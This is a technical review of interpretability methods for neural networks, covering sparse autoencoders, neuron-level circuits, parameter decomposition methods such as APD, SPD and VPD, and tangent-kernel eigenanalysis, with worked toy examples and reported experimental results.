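One response is to give the method more information, such as gradients. In the x² network, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) whenever all three neurons are active, so it reveals the right direction immediately. These gradients measure how the output responds to a change in activations, not in parameters, so they still help describe what the network computes. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, also uses gradients. It averages them over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise.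 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups with poor readouts.

Transcoders also help with the x² example, because they are trained to predict the layer's output, but they do not solve every case. A commenter on the post described a layer that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could split the curve into small pieces and map each piece to its rotated version, although the layer applies the same rotation to every point in the plane. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and said they thought of transcoders as a step in the right direction.

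Researchers can also test a feature they have found by changing the activations along its direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. In the x² network, this test would identify a direction that has no effect. But it would not prove that a direction with an effect is the right unit, because any direction that partly overlaps with (1, 2, 2) would also change the output.

Others doubt that the exact units matter. They argue that knowing a model represents red squares is useful, even if the model handles redness and squareness separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would also justify studying raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but which almost everyone had considered too confusing to study. Their critic answered that SAE features are easier to understand than neurons. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A feature that reliably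 accompanies dangerous behaviour may be enough for monitoring, but explaining how the behaviour arises requires the variables that produce it.

Studying weights directly also faces an objection. Suppose a classifier separates A from B. However well someone understands its weights, they can't say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, and the same weights might be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another. An explanation therefore needs to refer to the data somewhere, but activations aren't necessarily the right objects to decompose. A researcher could decompose the weights first and then use data to find out what each part does.

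### Do larger dictionaries settle down?

SAEs of different sizes often seem to share fewer features than we would expect if those features were real units. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. For example, "cats" might become "Siamese cats" and "Persian cats". In a related problem, absorption, a feature for words that begin with "e" might stop responding to "elephant" because a separate elephant feature already covers that word. Both happen because SAEs are trained to use as few active entries as possible.

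Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is partly a temporary effect of SAE size. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE of limited size recovers the most common ones. Their theory implies that a broad feature lost to splitting should come back once the SAE is large enough to hold both it and the narrow ones.

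They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Some broad features disappeared and then returned in larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

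These results weaken the complaint that SAE features are arbitrary products of size and training data. They do less to answer Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection, because a stable feature of the activations need not be a feature of the model. Peng and colleagues studied the models' outputs, which are representations of whole texts, so they did not test whether any later layer uses the features.

### The return of neurons

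SAEs also appeal to researchers partly because many believed that circuits made of neurons would be hopelessly large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these circuits had seemed so large partly because earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. When they used the neurons themselves, just before that mixing, they needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size.

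Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

where the score is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons came close to that, and neuron circuits were about as sparse as SAE circuits. The neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

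Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups as the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. However, subject–verb agreement is a simple task with template sentences. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

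Newer work suggests that the result extends beyond these tasks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each input raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage was one on which a neuron fires or random text. Some neurons still had several distinct roles. Cammarata, who also worked on that project, goes further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

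Neurons are activations too, so this evidence doesn't refute Chughtai and Bushnaq. A list of the three neurons in the x² network wouldn't identify the combination that matters. Arora and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they select neurons by their effect on the output, which uses information from later layers. Their results are stronger evidence against the assumption that researchers must train a new dictionary to find a small circuit.

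### Unused features can still affect training

The argument against SAEs concerns what a network computes now. It says little about whether activation features can predict training, and in a simple case they matter even when the network ignores them. Suppose a developer finetunes only the three output weights of the x² network. The gradient of the output with respect to those weights is just the list of activations, so for two inputs x and x'

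K(x, x') = h1(x)·h1(x') + h2(x)·h2(x') + h3(x)·h3(x').

The current output weights do not appear in this formula. They determine which direction the network uses now, but the first step of training can use every direction in which the activations vary. This is how the unused copy of t in network C affected training.

If the developer also trains earlier layers, activations alone no longer determine K, as in the example of networks A and B. An activation feature could therefore help predict finetuning, as persona vectors are supposed to, even if it describes the computation poorly. It could also describe the computation well without helping to predict finetuning.

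## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into mechanisms

In the x² network, the output weights showed which combination of neurons the next layer uses, but the activations did not. Parameter decomposition therefore starts with the weights. It treats them as one long vector and splits it into components that should each match one mechanism, such as a stored fact or a step in an algorithm.

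*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form a single direction in parameter space. If an input requires the fact, changing the weights along that direction should change the output. On all other inputs, deleting that part of the weights should not affect the output.

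### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

APD looks for components that meet three conditions, each with its own loss. The components must add up to the network's parameters, so the first loss is the mean squared difference between the parameters and the sum of the components. The network should use only a few components for each input, so APD ranks the components by their importance for that input, runs the network with only the sum of the top k as its weights, and penalizes the difference between the resulting output and the original. Each component should also be simple, so the third loss pushes its weight matrices towards low rank (the rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses). Without this condition, a single component containing the whole network would count as a perfect decomposition.

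The difficult step is the ranking. Measuring importance exactly would mean deleting the components in every possible combination, so APD estimates it from gradients. For a network with one output, the attribution of a component P on an input x depends on the inner product

∇f(x) · P.

The tangent kernel multiplies the same gradient by a second gradient to estimate the effect of a training step. APD multiplies it by a piece of the existing weights to estimate how much deleting that piece would change the output.

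This first-order estimate can be wrong because deleting a component is not a small change. For the two-weight network at x = 1, the gradient is (3, 2) and the parameters are (2, 3), so the estimate for the whole parameter vector is 12, but deleting it would lower the output by only 6. The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose that f(x) = min(1, w·x), with w = 3 and x = 1. Small changes to w don't affect the output, so the attribution is zero, but deleting w lowers the output from 1 to 0. Attention heads have a similar problem when one token receives nearly all the attention.

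Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so the right decomposition has one component per column. APD found five components that had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could have found at most two components.

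Another network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Each function returned x + max(0, x) for a different input. Although each function used several neurons and each neuron helped with several functions, APD found a component for each function. Deleting half the components usually had little effect as long as the ones for the current input remained. APD also worked on a version with the neurons divided between two layers, but more of its components mixed two functions.

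APD was not practical for real models. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance. In the 100-function network, APD split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, but a later method found that the matrix works as a single block, which the network uses for every input. A badly chosen k probably caused this mistake.

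### Replacing estimates with random ablation

That later method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method, SPD, deletes parts of the weights and checks what happens, instead of estimating the effect from gradients. It splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

If h is the list of activations entering the matrix, the subcomponent uvᵀ takes the dot product of h and v and outputs u scaled by that number. Storing two vectors takes far less memory than storing a copy of the network. SPD can use more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, which allows it to separate mechanisms that share neurons. Researchers can then group the subcomponents that work together into full components.

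Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which can be different for each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the whole subcomponent. A value of 0 means that someone could delete all of it, part of it or none of it without changing the output. In SPD, small trained networks predict g. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.25, for example, the mask can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. One loss penalises differences between the outputs of the masked and original networks, and another penalises high values of g. Training therefore lowers each g until further ablation would do too much damage.

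SPD removed the need to choose k, and its subcomponents in the five-feature network had almost exactly the right length. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of that network. APD failed on this version, but SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. A transcoder could keep adding narrower features to describe the same step, since its features don't have to add up to the network's weights. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network that computed 102 functions, though the results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

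Others then tried SPD on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they used it to find induction heads in a toy model and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 small.

### Why random ablation was not enough

Random masks test what happens on average, which can hide serious faults. Suppose 200 subcomponents have a causal importance of zero on some input. Half of them each add 0.1 to the output and the other half each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. Random masks would typically shift the output by only about 0.4, because most of the errors would still cancel. But deleting only the 100 that subtract would shift it by 10.

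*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports this kind of failure in a language model too. When researchers trained a decomposition with random masks alone, a deliberate search found masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was published in May 2026 and adds such a search to the training.

Testing many combinations also rules out decompositions that are merely lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training example, which produces the right output for that example and is marked as unimportant everywhere else. The network would always give the right answer with only the relevant component switched on, but the decomposition wouldn't explain how the network works. Switching on some of the supposedly unimportant components would expose the problem. If a decomposition passes this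 test, researchers can also combine their explanations of different inputs, because the components needed for one input should not interfere with another.

But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. The 200 subcomponents above might belong to circuits that the network isn't using, each adding a little harmless noise. An unrestricted search could add up this noise in one direction and make every circuit look important. When the researchers evaluate VPD, they therefore apply the same choices of r to every text in a batch. This makes it harder to exploit the noise in one text, but faults that affect many texts still show up.

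### VPD step by step

VPD repeats the following steps during training:

1. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, so that the total exactly equals the original matrix.
2. A separate network reads the model's activations and predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token. The remainder always has an importance of zero.
3. VPD creates one set of masks at random and another by gradient ascent, which adjusts r to make the model's output as wrong as possible.
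4. It runs the model with the masked weights and compares the predictions with the original ones. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
5. It updates the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance, to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the masks from gradient ascent | 0.5 |
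| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each gᵖ multiplied by log₂(1 + s) | 0.0001 |
| Size of the remainder | The mean squared entry of the remainder | 10,000,000 |

Here s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over the batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. High values make the optimisation easier, while low values come closer to counting the subcomponents that have any importance.

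The frequency loss discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens because it serves one mechanism on half of them and another on the rest. Splitting it in two would leave the importance loss unchanged, because the total would still be 1,000. But the frequency loss, before averaging, would fall from about 9,970 to 8,970, so adding this loss makes training favour the split.

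Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It also uses the whole text, both before and after each token, whereas the language model uses only the tokens so far. Its predictions may still be right, but knowing which subcomponents matter on a new text requires this second network, which nobody has interpreted.

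### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained alive, meaning their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 of these had causal importance above zero at each position in a text.

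The researchers ran the model without the remainder, using several kinds of masks, to see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents captured. They measured the next-token prediction loss and calculated how much of the original training run it would have taken to reach the same loss, which they call the pretraining compute recovered.

| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
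|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small increase in loss corresponds to a large amount of compute. The subcomponents that VPD marks as important match the loss of a model only about 12% of the way through its training. That is close to the figure of one tenth for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, but the comparison is rough because the autoencoder replaced only one layer of a far larger model.

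The adversarial results are more worrying. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave each of the 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so altering only weights that VPD marks as unimportant can make predictions far worse than uniform guessing. The researchers don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs, but they expect that substantially more is achievable.

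The mechanisms VPD found changed less than transcoder features did when the researchers varied how many were allowed. The number of live subcomponents stayed about the same when VPD was allowed half, twice or four times as many. Transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew, and many features split. In the smaller of two per-layer transcoders, 57% of features had more than one match in the larger. In a similar comparison for VPD, 2.7% of subcomponents did.

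The individual subcomponents were less stable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares runs that differ only in their random seeds, matching each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read, 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. By the same measure, per-layer transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81. Training transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does, lowered the scores to 0.44 for per-layer transcoders and 0.35 for cross-layer ones.

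This makes it hard to treat individual subcomponents as the network's true mechanisms. Some of the variation may be harmless. If a mechanism needs a block of rank 50, there are many equally good ways to split it into 50 subcomponents, and two runs may produce different splits. Grouping the subcomponents into full components could remove this variation, but the researchers rarely did this because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

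### Does VPD beat transcoders?

The main comparison replaced all four MLP layers with their decompositions. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did under three ways of counting the parts. But VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations.

VPD lost its clear advantage when all the methods were trained on the final output. Some transcoders then did better than VPD, but only in the conditions they had been trained for. For example, when each per-layer transcoder received the original model's activations, one set raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder received the output of the earlier ones, including their errors, those trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with these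 errors did worse on the original activations, because they had learned to compensate for errors that were no longer there. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. A masked VPD model still uses the original weights and nonlinear functions, so it has fewer opportunities to learn a different computation.

The researchers also tested whether each subcomponent had a coherent meaning. They gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way.

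VPD has the clear advantage of decomposing attention layers in the same way as MLP layers. In the second layer of the model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on nearly every token. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while deleting other query subcomponents had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several pieces. The attribution graphs from *Circuit Tracing*, which take attention patterns as given, would not have explained it.

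### Following a pronoun through the model

Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction and drew two graphs of how these subcomponents influence one another. For the smaller graph, they looked for the fewest subcomponents that would still produce "her" with everything else switched off. For the larger one, they also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masking of the other subcomponents.

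| Graph | Everything else off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Each entry is the probability of "her". According to the small graph, four subcomponents use attention in the last layer to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other two respond to "lost" and promote pronouns. Deleting the attention output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the attention part of this explanation is probably correct.

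But the explanation is very incomplete. The six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the full model does because they leave out the mechanisms that support other words. Adversarial masks on the rest of the model let those mechanisms overwhelm the prediction. The larger graph includes many of the parts needed to suppress them, but the researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts, and even this graph loses some of the prediction under adversarial masking. Many other studies look for small circuits without an adversarial test, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

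For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and the researchers again found a graph of six subcomponents. When they ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model also predicted "his". This suggests that the network defaults to male pronouns unless it detects a female subject.

VPD uses ablation to decide which subcomponents matter, but its graphs use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another. These estimates therefore have the same weakness as APD's gradient-based rankings, and can understate an influence that passes through saturated attention.

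### Editing a mechanism by hand

If a subcomponent performs one function, changing it should change that function and little else. The researchers tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They then edited one of the six so that the model would continue with "o", making a surprised face.

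The edit kept the direction that the subcomponent reads, v, and replaced the direction that it writes, u, with a new one that promotes "o":

W′ = W + (u_new − u)·vᵀ

This worked. Making u_new longer raised the probability of "o" but caused more side effects. The researchers measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after the emoticon, and on ordinary text where the subcomponent was unimportant. They compared the edit with LoRA adapters trained to make the same change with few side effects. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more on ordinary text. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer on both.

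The researchers had also picked a favourable task, because the model seemed to have several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment is good evidence that this subcomponent affects emoticons, but only weak evidence for parameter decomposition as a way to edit models. The method may be most useful when there are too few labelled examples to train an adapter well.

### Can components help predict finetuning?

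The emoticon edit shows the effect of one chosen change. It doesn't show which change training would make. Examining the LoRA adapters could have shown this, since they learned the same behaviour from examples. But the published comparison covers only the outputs, so we don't know whether the adapters changed the emoticon subcomponents or produced the behaviour in another way.

A search of arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no study that used components from APD, SPD or VPD to forecast the effects of finetuning. The search did not cover forums or other websites, so there may be unpublished or informal attempts. The closest result was *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), which estimates before finetuning which parts of a model will matter afterwards. It extrapolates along the direction of the gradient on the new data and does not rely on parameter decomposition.

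*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes a way to connect the two, though without testing it. Subcomponents are directions in parameter space, and so are gradients, which means that researchers could measure how much they overlap. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient of the loss is δhᵀ, where h is the list of activations entering the matrix and δ lists how fast the loss changes with each of the matrix's outputs. Its inner product with a subcomponent uvᵀ is

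(u · δ)(v · h).

If the derivative of the loss with respect to a subcomponent's strength is negative, a small step of gradient descent strengthens the subcomponent, and if it is positive, the step weakens it. For example, if finetuning on insecure code greatly strengthened a subcomponent that was also important in conversations about deception, a developer would have a specific reason to test for dishonesty before completing the training run.

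The causal importance scores alone would not be enough for such a forecast. A subcomponent can have zero importance on the finetuning data and still overlap strongly with the gradient, because importance depends on the effect of deleting existing weights.

A larger problem is that training can also create something new. Strengthening and weakening the 38,912 existing subcomponents can change the weights in at most 38,912 independent directions, out of about 28 million. Real gradients may overlap with the subcomponents much more than random directions would, but this would need measuring. In network B, which computed the same function as network A but learned differently, 25/27 of the squared length of the first gradient lies along a weight that is currently zero, so no component that describes the existing weights would need to include it.

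The researchers recognise that some updates would modify subcomponents or add new ones. Allowing the directions u to change would cover many more updates, including their own emoticon edit. But with enough different directions v, changes to u could describe any update, and in many different ways, so the description would no longer be very informative about what the network was learning.

They also suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning. This would include new mechanisms, but it could only explain a training run that had already happened. Another suggestion is to decompose a model using only a narrow set of texts, which might make VPD practical for larger models. A developer could use the finetuning data for this, but would then miss mechanisms that matter only on other inputs, where unexpected side effects would appear.

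## Finding features in gradients: kernel eigenanalysis and gradient dictionaries

While parameter decomposition splits up a network's existing weights, three other methods split up its gradients, which can also point along directions that the network does not use yet. Researchers have mostly used these methods to look for things that a trained network already represents or does. The methods might seem best suited to studying how its parameters would change, since gradients determine the first effect of a training step.

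### How an eigenvector becomes a feature

For N inputs, the tangent kernel K is a table with N rows and N columns. An eigenvector of this table is a list u of N numbers that keeps its direction when multiplied by the table:

K u = Λ u

The eigenvalue Λ is a single number. The eigenvector u has one entry for each input, which serves as that input's score. A feature such as "the next word is a verb" also gives every input a score, so researchers can compare the two sets of scores directly. Lin conjectures that in trained networks, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that the network has learned.

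Network B from the earlier example shows why this needs testing. It outputs s, and its kernel is 2·s·s' + 25·t·t'. On the four inputs where s and t are each 1 or −1, the leading eigenvector lists the values of t, with an eigenvalue of 100, and the next lists the values of s, with an eigenvalue of 8. So the top "feature" of network B is t, which appears in neither its output nor its hidden activations.

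The eigenvalue measures how quickly the network could learn a pattern. If B trains on all four inputs at once with a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes about 10% of any error that follows t, but only 0.8% of any error that follows s. A large eigenvalue may mean that the network already relies on a pattern, or only that it would learn it easily.

An eigenvector u can also score inputs outside the original set. To score a new input x, Lin multiplies each entry of u by the kernel between that entry's input and x, then adds the results. For B's leading eigenvector, the score is 100·t.

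### Larger tables

A network with C outputs has a kernel value for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs. Lin reduces these values to a matrix in two ways. The per-class version keeps a single output and has one row for each of the N inputs. The flattened version has a row for each combination of input and output, so it has N × C rows. Either version can be layerwise, using only the gradients for one layer's weights. This helps locate a feature and prevents a layer with very large gradients from dominating the others.

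The gradients quickly become too large to store. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters, they would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Lin therefore uses Lanczos iteration, which only needs to multiply K by a list of numbers. A computer can do this without storing K. It adds up the gradients, each weighted by its number in the list, to get one direction in parameter space, then calculates how fast each output changes along that direction.

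Repeated multiplication increases the share of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In network B, equal parts of s and t become 12.5 parts t to one part s after one multiplication, and about 156 to one after two. Lanczos iteration combines the lists from every multiplication, so it can estimate several eigenvectors at once. Lin uses 2k multiplications to estimate the top k eigenvectors.

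### A network that adds remainders

Lin first tested the idea on a small network that takes two numbers from 0 to 28 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 29. For example, the answer for 20 and 15 is 6. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons, each of which squares its input.

Earlier researchers had worked out how networks like this solve the task. The first layer turns a and b into waves, such as cos(2πka/29) for different frequencies k. Squaring a sum of these waves produces waves in a + b and a − b. The output layer combines the waves in a + b so that they reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. There are 14 frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so each of the four families of waves (in a, b, a + b and a − b) has 28 members.

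The kernel's eigenvalues fell sharply after the 56th eigenvector and again after the 112th, giving two blocks of 56, each the right size for two families. To compare a block with a family, Lin added up the squared inner products between their members. A score of 28, the maximum, means the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves in a and b, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b and a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28 / 841 = 1.86 expected by chance, where 841 is the number of possible pairs of numbers. Networks trained with 19, 23 or 31 in place of 29 also had two blocks of the expected sizes.

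But these scores are weaker evidence for waves than they seem, because the 28 waves in a can be added together to make any function of a with an average of zero. The first block would therefore score just as well if the network had represented a and b in a completely different way. The second block's score shows that its eigenvectors depend on the sum or the difference of a and b, but not that the network uses waves to compute that sum or difference. Because the difference is not the answer to the task, its presence suggests that the block reflects the network's intermediate steps as well as its training labels.

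### A feature that is there before training

The first block already matches the waves in a and b at initialisation, when the weights are random, so the network cannot have learned this feature. This is the hardest result to reconcile with Lin's conjecture.

Lin traces the match to the way the network receives its inputs. Each possible value of a has its own input neuron, and so does each value of b. Two pairs of numbers therefore share an active input neuron only if they have the same a or the same b. Let m be the number of positions in which two pairs agree, so that m is 1 for (3, 5) and (3, 9) but 0 for (3, 5) and (4, 6). If the hidden layer is wide and its weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the kernel is approximately

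K = constant + β·m²

for some positive number β. Any function of a alone with an average of zero is an eigenvector of this table, with an eigenvalue of 31β, and the same goes for b. Together these functions account for 56 eigenvectors. The constant function is another eigenvector, and the remaining 784 all have an eigenvalue of 2β. The block of 56 therefore stands out by a factor of more than 15 before training starts.

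The initial kernel does not depend on the correct answers, so the same block would be there if the network were about to learn multiplication or random labels. Lin suggests that someone could perhaps have used this block to predict the network's use of Fourier features, but that seems too strong. At most, the initial kernel shows which patterns this architecture can easily learn from this kind of input.

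The second block is better evidence of learning, because its overlap with the waves in a + b starts low and rises during training. Other experiments could therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network as a control, and discount anything that appears in both networks.

### The transformer and its activations

Lin next studied a one-layer transformer trained on the same task. Transformers like this learn waves at only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed and were 1 and 12 in the main run. For each of several weight matrices, Lin compared the leading eigenvectors with the waves at these frequencies. The best-matching family scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4, while random vectors scored at most 0.16. Neither the architecture nor the data could have singled out frequencies 1 and 12, so this experiment avoids both problems with the first.

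The match was weaker with other seeds. One run that solved the task perfectly had scores of 2.70 to 3.94 out of 4. Another, which reached only 67% accuracy on new examples, had scores of 3.43 to 5.45 out of 8.

These results also may not have needed gradients. For the last weight matrix, the layerwise kernel is the inner product of the final activations on two inputs, as it was for the output weights of the x² network. Its eigenvectors are what principal component analysis (PCA) would find in those activations if it skipped subtracting the mean. Lin shows that the kernel for the MLP layer's output weights has the same form, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the inputs.

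Four of the six matches in the main run came from these two matrices, so an ordinary analysis of activations would have found them too. The kernel also includes how sensitive the later computation is on each input, but only for earlier weights. The other two matches, for the attention and MLP input weights, are therefore more interesting evidence for Lin's method.

### Grammar in a small language model

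The most realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, an 18-layer language model. Lin collected 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and used software to label the model's predicted next word for 14 grammatical features, such as noun, plural and past tense.

For each layer, Lin found the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP output weights. Gemma has 262,144 possible output tokens, which would make the flattened table enormous. But the outputs are all a fixed linear function of 640 activations at the end of the network, so Lin could recover the same eigenvectors from the gradients of those activations.

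Half of the passages were used to choose the best eigenvector for each grammatical feature, and the other half to test it. The measure was the probability that a random passage with the feature scores higher than a random passage without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline was the top 25 PCA directions of each layer's activations, chosen in the same way.

| Next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
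|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Infinitive verb | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel outperformed PCA on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person. In three more samples of passages, it did so in 36 of 41 comparisons. The advantage is consistent but usually modest, and PCA is a weak baseline. Lin did not compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, because 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one. The kernel method has the advantage of needing so little data, but a researcher could train an autoencoder on other text and apply it to these passages.

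The comparison may not isolate the contribution of gradients either. The kernel for the MLP output weights depends on the activations of the MLP neurons, but the PCA baseline used the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Part of the kernel's advantage might therefore come from using neuron activations, which could be tested by running PCA on them.

The eigenvectors may also track something simpler than the grammar of the next word, such as the last word of the passage. Lin prints the 20 passages that score highest on an "infinitive verb" eigenvector, and 15 of them end with the word "to". A network might not need training to group passages by their last word, so an untrained control would have helped, but the experiment has none. All of Lin's results are also correlational, because nobody changed the network along one of these directions to see whether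 its behaviour changed as expected.

### The lazy regime

The theory that first made the kernel important does not settle whether its eigenvectors are features. It gives them an exact role only when the kernel barely changes during training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They define it as training in which the network stays close to its linearisation,

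f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ stands for all the parameters and θ₀ for their initial values. Before this work, researchers mainly associated such behaviour with very wide networks. Chizat and colleagues showed that it depends on scale, and that almost any model can train this way. With squared error, training is lazy if

(size of the error) × (curvature of the output) / (slope of the output)²

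is far below 1. In that case, the network can correct its error before its slopes have changed much. The two-weight network can be on either side of this line. Suppose that it trains on x = 1 in tiny steps until it gives the correct output:

| Initial weights | Correct output | Ratio | K before training | K after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 3 | 5 | 0.08 | 13 | 11.2 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.3 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

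The kernel shrinks by 14% in the upper case and grows about fifteenfold in the lower one.

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) explains that, for well-behaved training of a very wide network, essentially the only choice left is how much the hidden activations change. Training is "lazy" if they hardly change and "rich" if they change a lot, in which case the network learns new features.

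In the lazy regime, the kernel's eigenvectors describe training completely, because the error along each one shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. But they are fixed before training begins, so they cannot be features the network has learned. In the rich regime, the eigenvectors can reflect learning, but the theory no longer guarantees that they will. Lin says the networks in these experiments are not lazy, and calls kernel eigenanalysis a theoretically motivated empirical conjecture.

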